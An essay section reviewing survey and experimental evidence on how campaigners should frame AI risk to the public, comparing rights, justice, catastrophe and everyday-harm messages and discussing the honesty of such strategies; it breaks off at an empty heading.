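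The same risk appears in campaigns for animals. Welfare groups ask farmers to treat animals better, which resembles a charity frame because humans remain in charge and are asked to be kind. More radical groups hold that humans have no right to use animals at all. *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs* (Espinosa and Treich, 2021) tested both kinds of message. Participants read one or the other and could then donate, sign petitions and subscribe to a newsletter about plant-based food. Both messages weakened people's justifications for eating meat, but the welfare message had no significant effect on what they did, and the radical one may have made them do less. Espinosa and Treich attributed this to reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be telling you what to do.

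The animal result may not carry over to AI, because accepting that message meant giving up something readers enjoyed and implied that they were violating rights themselves. AI campaigners can instead tell readers that a company is violating their rights, which is much more comfortable to hear. The immigration result may be closer, because it concerns a right that the law had not clearly recognised. Neither result gives campaigners reason to expect that the word "rights" will mobilise people by itself.

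### Fairness, rights and justice in messages about AI

The FrameWorks Institute tested all three ideas in messages about AI bias. In the second of its three surveys, one group read that all people should have what they need to do well, another that all people have fundamental rights, and a third that all people must be treated impartially, fairly and reasonably. All three passages also criticized putting private interests and profits before the public interest, mentioned Black, Brown and low-income communities, and called on readers to demand corporate accountability. Because the passages were otherwise so alike, the survey compared values better than most message tests do.

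The FrameWorks Institute recommends that campaigners appeal to justice, but makes no comparable recommendation for rights or fairness. It reports that the justice passage helped people see how biased AI harms communities of colour and people with low incomes, but it has published no figures for any of the three passages. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the rights passage had no effect or did almost as well as the justice one.

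The justice passage might also have performed better because, like other FrameWorks messages, it contained answers to the questions that followed. It said that AI causes "disproportionate harm" to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and respondents were then asked whether biased AI disproportionately affects people of colour. The rights passage said that AI could violate people's rights, especially in the same communities, but did not use the word "harm".

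In the same survey, the FrameWorks Institute asked about a policy that resembles the invented testing bill. It described an "ethical impact assessment", an independent study of an AI system's benefits and risks, particularly for the human rights of vulnerable people. It then asked how strongly people supported requiring one from new AI companies, and whether existing companies should have to stop using and developing AI until they had passed one. The institute's published graphs omit the answers, which would show whether readers of the rights passage supported such a requirement more than readers of the justice passage did.

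Focus groups gave another reason for caution. The FrameWorks Institute reports that when participants discussed real examples of injustice, such as police using AI to decide where to patrol, they turned from AI as an existential threat towards preventing harm. A similar shift occurred when they read that AI isn't conscious. This is a drawback for campaigners worried about extinction, but people who have learned to ask who controls AI and who benefits from it could ask the same questions about a company building a dangerous system.

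### The testing bill as charity and as a right

A charity-style presentation of AI risk has experts and donors protecting a public that does nothing for itself. Here is the invented bill in that style:

> Most people cannot protect themselves from dangerous AI. A few experts can protect them, and with your support they will. The most capable AI systems should pass independent tests before release.

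In a rights-style presentation, people have a claim that nobody should expose them to grave risk without their consent:

> Nobody may gamble with your life without asking you. AI companies are building systems that could put everyone in danger, and they never asked. The most capable AI systems should pass independent tests before release.

The first message makes the reader a supporter of other people's work and gives her no particular reason to be angry with anyone. The second gives her a complaint of her own and names the people who should answer it. Campaigners have used versions of the second message. A March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems said that decisions about the future of civilisation must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong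 public support for lifting the ban and scientific agreement that the development could be done safely.

Even without the word "rights", the consent argument has the advantage that people can accept it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a company believes that its next system has a 2% chance of causing one. People can argue for years about whether the true figure is 2% or 0.2%, and most have no way to judge. But someone who accepts the consent argument thinks the company wrongs people by exposing them to the risk without their consent, even if the catastrophe never happens. In the same way, a stranger who plays Russian roulette with your head does something terrible to you even if the gun doesn't fire. To object, she needs to believe only that the danger is serious, which is easier to establish than that disaster is likely.

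A survey experiment could test whether the argument persuades the public by comparing the two messages with the neutral wording of the bill. It should measure support for the bill, donations and willingness to write to a representative separately. It should also include a version that names the company and keeps the anger but doesn't mention consent. Without that version, a better result for the second message might only show that people like having someone to blame.

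### Everyone is a victim

A charity can photograph a hungry child, but AI safety campaigners can't photograph the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They could invent a victim or describe the reader's own children, though neither is quite what researchers tested with Rokia. The lack of real victims may be less of a handicap than it once seemed, because the identifiable victim effect now appears small.

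In a catastrophe that threatened everyone, the victims would include the reader, the donors and the experts. That removes much of what people dislike about charity appeals, since a donor in London who pays for AI safety research is also protecting herself and can hardly look down on the people she is helping. A different hierarchy might remain, between those who understand the technology and those who don't. Because many of the experts work for AI companies, asking the public to leave decisions to experts can sound like asking them to trust the companies.

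Much of the money for AI safety work also comes from a few foundations and wealthy individuals, who are unlikely to base their decisions on public advertising. The trade-off that divided aid charities is therefore weaker here, because an AI safety group can drop the charity frame without losing many small donations. It mostly needs political support from the public, and an appeal to trust experts and send money gives people little to do at an election.

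One difficulty with the rights frame is that a right against risk needs a duty-bearer, someone who must act or refrain from acting because of it. In the second message, the duty-bearer is the AI company. But if one company holds back and its rivals carry on, the public may be no safer, so the duty would have to fall on governments too, including foreign ones. A campaigner who says "you have a right not to face this risk" should be ready to say who must guarantee it.

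The right also needs limits, because every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death without asking them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson started from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but saw that a strict version would make ordinary life impossible. He therefore allowed exceptions when a risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, you and I may put up with the danger from each other's cars so that we can both travel.

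AI companies could use this exception by arguing that everyone will benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods, and that sick people waiting for a cure never consented to a delay. Critics would reply that the system is unfair because a few companies choose the level of risk and collect most of the profit, while people who build no AI impose no risk in return. The argument would then be about justice as much as consent. This may help campaigners, since people can object to how the benefits and dangers are distributed without agreeing on what a right against risk would mean.

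Independent tests would not satisfy a strict right to consent, because showing that a system is less dangerous than people feared is not the same as getting their permission to release it. The nearest thing to permission from a whole population is a law that its elected representatives have passed, so a supporter of the bill could present it as the public's way of setting terms. That argument works only for people who can vote for those representatives. Someone in Kenya would face much the same danger from an American system but would have no vote in American elections.

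## Catastrophe and everyday harm

Campaigners who tell people they never consented to a risk still have to say what the risk is. They can use a catastrophe frame, which stresses mass death, loss of human control or extinction caused by AI, or an everyday-harm frame, which stresses dangers closer to ordinary life, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. The choice is hardest for campaigners who fear extinction most but suspect the public would rather hear about jobs.

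Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise these campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They write that logic and leading experts support the case for worrying about extinction, but they complain that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but that share has not grown, and people still rank AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

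### Death, doubling and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, so a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch their attention and then make them dismiss it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster sounds unrealistic. They also engage most with what affects their own lives, and a parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

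The claim about death relies on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. In this theory, people hold off the fear of death by relying on their culture's worldview and their self-esteem, so a reminder of death should make them defend both. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about watching television. Everyone then reads one essay that praises the United States and another that criticises it. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic author more strongly.

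*Many Labs 4* (2019) repeated a classic experiment of this kind in 21 laboratories with 2,220 people and could not reproduce the effect. Pyszczynski and other defenders of the theory replied that the organisers had departed from their own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many different inclusion rules and still found little support for the effect. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic suggests that a review by Chen and colleagues, which found more than 800 studies of the hypothesis, may discredit the theory for good.

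The theory's claim that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind has held up better. Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, describes a study of 3,447 people in which 22 laboratories in 11 countries found this effect. It was strongest when researchers measured the thoughts immediately. This fits poorly with the usual version of the theory, in which people first push such thoughts aside and only later have them return.

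A message about extinction probably makes people think about death, but the evidence that they then reject the message is weak. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and found that frightening messages usually moved people in the intended direction, although many of those messages concerned dangers, such as smoking, that a person can do something about. Trippenbach and colleagues' example of a successful story also reminds people of death. It is about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

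The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much stronger. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every six months, it will be 64 times as high after three years. Someone who watches the first doubling and expects the same increase every six months will predict only a sevenfold rise. Psychologists have found this error since the 1970s, even in educated people who know about the bias. But people can learn to correct it. Early in the Covid pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that helping Americans avoid the mistake made them more supportive of social distancing.

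The bias less clearly explains why warnings about extinction fail. Mass unemployment also depends on rapid progress in AI, so the bias should weaken warnings about jobs too. And the claim "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" includes no growth rate that people could misjudge.

The claim about personal experience draws on the self-reference effect, a well-established finding about memory. Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977) asked people different questions about a list of adjectives, such as what a word meant or whether it described them. People later recalled more of the words when they had been asked whether the words described them. But remembering a word is very different from joining a campaign, and political scientists have often found that people's personal stake in a policy poorly predicts their opinion of it. In *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics* (1980), Sears and colleagues found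 that ideology, party loyalty and racial attitudes predicted Americans' views on issues such as health insurance and school busing far better than self-interest did.

A simpler idea may be enough, namely that people worry more readily about dangers they can picture. Trippenbach and colleagues use a version of it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved its audience in a way that AI takeover does not. They point out that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

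### Eighteen messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran a MaxDiff survey of 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four random messages, so a typical message appeared about 3,500 times.

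Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

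The survey had no control group, and a MaxDiff compares messages only with each other, so even a message that changes minds can come last. The separate polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite show a much smaller gap. In them, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, 60% about its effect on relationships, and about 60% about losing control of it. Large differences may appear only when people have to choose between messages.

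Three messages are also very few from which to judge a theme. One of the mental health messages read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". People disliked it so much that it pulled down the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two about as often for best as for worst. The statistics of small samples show how serious this is. If the three messages stand for everything a campaigner might say on a theme, and their scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for the theme's true average extends

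$$\frac{4.30\,s}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 2.5\,s$$

either side of the observed one. (The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three scores give such a poor estimate of $s$.) Surveying more people would hardly narrow this interval. Only writing more messages would.

The results also don't divide as neatly between catastrophe and everyday harm as the paper's title suggests. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better as a theme than inequality and mental health, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A danger's unfamiliarity may put people off more than its scale. Personal experience doesn't fully explain the results either, since children were the second most popular theme among people without children.

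The jobs theme was successful, but people who find a jobs message the most compelling may respond by retraining rather than taking political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a particular problem for the self-reference argument, because a danger that feels personal can also feel like a private problem. Children may be the better theme for a campaign, since hardly anyone thinks a child should deal with a harmful chatbot alone, and all three messages about children did consistently well.

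The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their jobs are in advocacy and communications, so they understand campaigns but also have a professional interest in finding that the right message can move the public. Their survey is good evidence that most Americans find written warnings about extinction less compelling than warnings about jobs or children.

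### The distraction hypothesis

Other critics worry that catastrophe frames attract so much attention that they distract people from present harms. In 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that people should focus on the real harm AI does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". A *Nature* editorial that year told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether doing so draws attention away from biased algorithms and deepfake pornography.

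Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this distraction hypothesis in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, involved 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic, either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

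Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table compares people who saw the catastrophe headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. The adjusted values are in brackets.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
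|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | 0.28 (under 0.01) | – | 0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | 0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | 0.18 (under 0.01) | – | 0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | 0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | 0.36 (0.37) | 0.07 (0.71) |
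| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | 0.11 (0.67) |

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If those headlines had distracted people from present harms, the last four rows would be negative. Only one is negative, a drop of 0.42 in how much people thought present harms would matter, and it just missed significance after adjustment. That drop deserves some weight, but it did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category.

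The paper's title is a little too confident, but the p-values give a rough estimate of how large a distraction effect the experiments could have missed. For the impact of present harms in Study 3, the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.40, so a drop of more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale is unlikely. People still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

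This evidence concerns only what individuals think shortly after reading headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction happens in institutions with limited money, expertise and time, such as a regulator that must divide ten inspectors between hiring software and bioweapons.

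*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the institutional version of the distraction argument. One form holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which crowd out concern for present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did cause some of the hype, critics would still have to show that the hype reduced efforts against present harms. Technology executives who warn about the distant future while resisting rules today could certainly distract from those harms, but critics need to show that the warnings caused the distraction.

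American policy in 2023 shows little sign that talk of extinction distracted from everyday harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued after months of publicity about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and workers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. He thinks groups focused on AI safety and those focused on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, despite being unwilling to cooperate.

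### Preferring a message and being moved by it

Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with those of Trippenbach and colleagues, though they can seem to conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message people preferred, while Hoes and Gilardi tested whether one worry displaced another. Someone could pick the jobs message over the extinction message every time and still become more worried about extinction after reading about it, while worrying about their job as much as before. People in both studies found present harms easier to take seriously.

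A third experiment asked whether reading about AI's risks or benefits changes opinions about AI and its regulation. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, published in the journal *Science Communication*, had some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and others a similar one on its risks. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The risks were mostly everyday ones, in areas such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. On seven-point scales, with 3,036 people in the analysis, the results were:

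| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and so on | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | 0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | 0.31 |

This is better evidence for everyday-harm frames than a ranking, because it shows that reading about such harms can increase support for regulation. The increase was only about a quarter the size of the change in people's expectations, which fits the earlier evidence that raising worry is easier than raising support for a policy. The article also reduced people's belief that science solves more problems than it creates, which could be a drawback for a campaign that relies on scientists' warnings. The effect sizes are uncertain because the researchers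 removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so these exclusions may have left the treatment groups with more attentive people.

Nobody in this experiment read about extinction alone, so it doesn't show whether a catastrophe article would have done better or worse. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition in some of their experiments, but they report no results for either in their article. The message tests now available don't show which frame would work best. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to read about jobs, children, extinction or nothing, then measure their support for a particular law and where they rank AI among other issues. They should also contact the participants again a month later.

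### Whether it is honest to talk about something else

Suppose a campaigner is deeply worried that AI could cause human extinction, but she goes door to door talking about the risks chatbots pose to children. Everything she says is true. A parent signs her petition for a new law without knowing why she wants it. Critics of this strategy object that it misleads the parent and that it may produce a law that protects children but does nothing to prevent extinction.

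The usual reply to the charge of dishonesty is that people in a coalition often want the same thing for different reasons. Parents and insurance companies both want smoke alarms, and neither has to explain its motives to the other. If the petition describes the law accurately and the campaigner does care about children, the parent gets what she signed for. The reply is weaker if the campaign then uses her name to lobby for something she may oppose, such as a halt to AI development, or if the campaigner would lose interest in the children once the law had passed.

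Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories partly because of the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They say such stories help to make AI a public issue "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner may therefore benefit from her audience misjudging how common such cases are. She could avoid exploiting this mistake by also saying plainly how much is known about their frequency, though the story might lose some of its force.

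In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed judging a questionable practice by whether one could defend it openly to reasonable people. Trippenbach and colleagues have at least published their strategy, and they want campaigners to publicly link everyday harms to wider reforms. A leaflet about children that also mentioned the organisation's fear of human extinction would easily pass Bok's test, and the parent could then decide for herself whether to sign.

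The complaint about ineffective laws is harder to answer. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over chatbot suicides could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental agenda. But they admit that a campaign might achieve only age limits or content warnings that calm the public without giving regulators new powers, or that companies might dismiss the issue as a moral panic.

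Some of their four measures would carry over better than others. The same law can protect a whistleblower who reports a harmful chatbot and one who reports a dangerous experiment. Tests are more specific, since checking how a model responds to a suicidal teenager reveals little about whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Liability is least useful against extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Laws inspired by harm to customers tend to apply when a product goes on sale, but a company could lose control of a system while still testing it.

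In 2025, California passed one law on everyday harm from AI and one on catastrophic risk. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A company could fully comply with SB 243 without anyone checking its models for dangerous abilities, so SB 243 was not a substitute for SB 53. But legislators passed both in the same session, which suggests that protecting children did not end their interest in AI.

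Campaigners who follow the strategy also have reason to worry that it could distract people from the risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophe does not reduce concern about present harms, but it does not follow that years of campaigning about chatbots would leave concern about extinction intact.

### Saying it plainly

Some of the people most worried about extinction reject the everyday-harm strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that he expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

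The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained its approach in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. It fears that the usual legislative compromises would weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until it was useless. It expects strong enough laws only if policymakers understand that advanced AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It also thinks audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them and are tired of it, so bluntness may earn more trust than a carefully chosen message.

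Nate Soares, the institute's president, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners take their cue from the speaker. He thinks they will treat extinction as an embarrassing belief if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious danger. On this view, years of hinting at "AI risks" may have helped to make extinction sound absurd. The MaxDiff survey cannot test this because its participants read sentences on a screen, without a speaker.

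There is a little evidence that a plain explanation of catastrophic AI risk can persuade readers. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute article that explained superintelligence through an analogy with a young business owner. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are not differences from a control group, so some of the change may reflect readers telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had control groups and provide firmer evidence that headlines about catastrophe modestly raise concern about it.

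Much of the disagreement stems from what each side wants governments to do. A campaigner who would be content with audits and safety tests can reasonably hope to win them by talking about children. But nobody would support a worldwide ban on superintelligence just to stop chatbots from giving teenagers bad advice. A campaigner who wants a ban has to convince people that superintelligence could kill them, even if that message ranks poorly. Her audience also differs if, like the institute, she hopes to convince policymakers as well as the public.

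A plain warning about extinction can also be concrete. In the same *Time* article, Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about a little girl who had lost a tooth, and about the fear that she would not get the chance to grow up. Trippenbach and colleagues tested children and existential risk as separate themes, so their ranking does not show how people would respond to a message that combines them, as Yudkowsky's does. The conservatives in the August 2026 dial tests heard about both kinds of danger, but those tests cannot show which part persuaded them.

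## What makes catastrophic risk believable

A warning about human extinction can fail because people don't believe it, or because they believe it but give it little attention. Trippenbach and colleagues describe barriers of both kinds, and they need different remedies. Describing more deaths won't persuade someone who thinks AI could never escape human control, because he doesn't believe any of those deaths would happen. If someone already accepts the danger but worries more about rent, explaining again how it might happen will do little to change that.

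Many Americans seem to be in her position. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is a harsh description, since a voter who left AI out of the top two might still rank it third. Some of the 27% may also have chosen "likely" without much conviction, in which case they don't fully believe the warning either.

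Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied people who reject the warning. It showed 1,101 Americans a 2023 statement, signed by many AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
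|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The statement invited the most common reason by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so that reason may not show a lack of concern about AI. Someone who thinks nuclear war matters more could still support a law on AI. Most of the other reasons are about whether the risk is believable. Many people saw no reason to worry now because AI can't cause extinction today, but they didn't explain why it couldn't do so soon. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, so these percentages describe the objections they raise, and answering an objection may not change their opinion.

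### Arguing the case

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls that tested whether arguments change people's estimates of AI risk. The research group ran the polls in 2024 with about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

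At first, the arguments seemed to backfire. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each one, and among people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments and surveyed 500 more people. About 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, but the average rise was only about 1.3 percentage points, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

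The counterarguments are the most likely reason for the reversal, though AI Impacts compared separate rounds of the poll instead of randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments.

The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button to choose a range. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates even before reading anything, perhaps because buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. Those with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice, so some of those changes may have been accidental.

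One of the eleven texts was a dummy. Its stated topic was how AI might threaten humanity, but its only argument was that AI could contribute a lot to music production. People found it the third most compelling text, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. Asking people which argument they find convincing may therefore be a poor way to test messages. The result also suggests that many respondents were not reading very closely.

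Because each text had only about 45 readers, the order of the others is uncertain. The arguments that raised estimates the most were about human affairs getting out of control, through people's own aims, catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile agent came next. This fits the FrameWorks Institute's observation that Americans find it easier to blame harm on bad people than on the technology.

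A live audience that spent an hour on the subject was easier to persuade. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

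The median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. That sounds more dramatic than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median had to jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. In all, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. How much they moved depended on what they already knew (the table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject):

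| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on why AI might kill everyone. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, and some people may have given a higher number after the talk because they felt they should. Forty people who answered the first survey did not complete the second, and those Soares had failed to convince may have been more likely to leave. Soares also had an interest in the result because he was both the speaker and an author of the study.

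Even so, nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered theirs, which random changes would rarely produce. The newcomers started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so having further to go doesn't explain why they moved most. More likely, they heard considerations that the others already knew. They also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is quite a lot after one evening with one speaker.

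The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried, while people in the 2024 polls who saw objections became less worried. One difference is that Soares could answer the objections, whereas in the polls they came last and nobody replied. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999), a review of many experiments, found that messages that raise and refute objections tend to persuade better than messages that ignore them, while messages that raise objections without refuting them tend to do worse. A campaigner who mentions, as Kestin did, that AI systems trained on human writing may learn human values should be ready to explain why she is still worried.

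### Experts and executives

Of the arguments that AI Impacts tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of extinction risk. This is surprising, because few people can check an argument about superintelligence themselves and it would be reasonable for them to rely on those who can. A reader of the results suggested that the argument did badly because its text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, when the median respondent had already said 11%. A respondent at the median who trusted the experts would have had good reason to lower their estimate.

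Wilson's pilot study tested four texts, which covered expert opinion, how AI might pursue goals too literally, superintelligence and a gradual loss of control. About 25 people read each text. He found no significant difference between the four, but a study this small could have missed a fairly large effect.

Climate communicators have often told people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,048 people to read a news article, the same article with a statement of this consensus, the statement alone or neither. The statement raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree, but did not change their other attitudes to climate change. Similar messages have had some success in promoting AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which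 consensus messages increased perceived agreement among scientists, which in turn increased people's hope and their support for AI research.

Campaigners who fear extinction can't copy this approach because there is no such consensus. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Campaigners could honestly say that many researchers think extinction is a real possibility. That should still alarm people, since few would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing, but taking an improbable danger seriously is harder than accepting a fact.

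Scientists who warn about AI may also lack credibility. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that in University of Pennsylvania surveys from 2023 to 2025, Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists, mainly because they worried that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. This distrust does not necessarily make people ignore warnings, because someone who distrusts AI scientists for this reason already accepts part of what the worried scientists are saying.

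The best experiment on messengers concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce buildings' energy use, two read that AI could come to use as much electricity as a whole country, and the fifth was a control. Within each pair, one text cited a scientific source and the other cited a news article.

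On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised belief that AI would benefit the environment by about 20 points, whether it cited a scientist or the news. The negative text lowered it by 28 points when it cited a scientist and by 30 when it cited the news. The source made a significant difference to only one outcome, people's preference for a fridge with AI. The negative text also increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about five points, far less than it changed beliefs.

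This is good evidence that the facts in a message can matter more than a brief mention of their source. But the contrast between the sources was weak, because the mention was so brief and the news article was also reporting research. Both sources came across as ordinary reporters of facts, and neither was a politician or celebrity whom half the audience disliked. The texts also gave specific figures, such as a comparison with Ireland's electricity use, so Brodeur and colleagues tested new information as well as framing. Readers can check much less of a claim about extinction, so they may depend more on who is making it.

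Executives' warnings about their own products could be especially convincing because they seem to go against their companies' interests. But a listener may wonder why an executive who thinks a product could kill everyone keeps making it, and conclude that he is boasting about how powerful it is. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked Americans about a warning by Elon Musk. The warning resonated with many of them, but most did not trust him to manage the risk.

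### The Hugging Face incident

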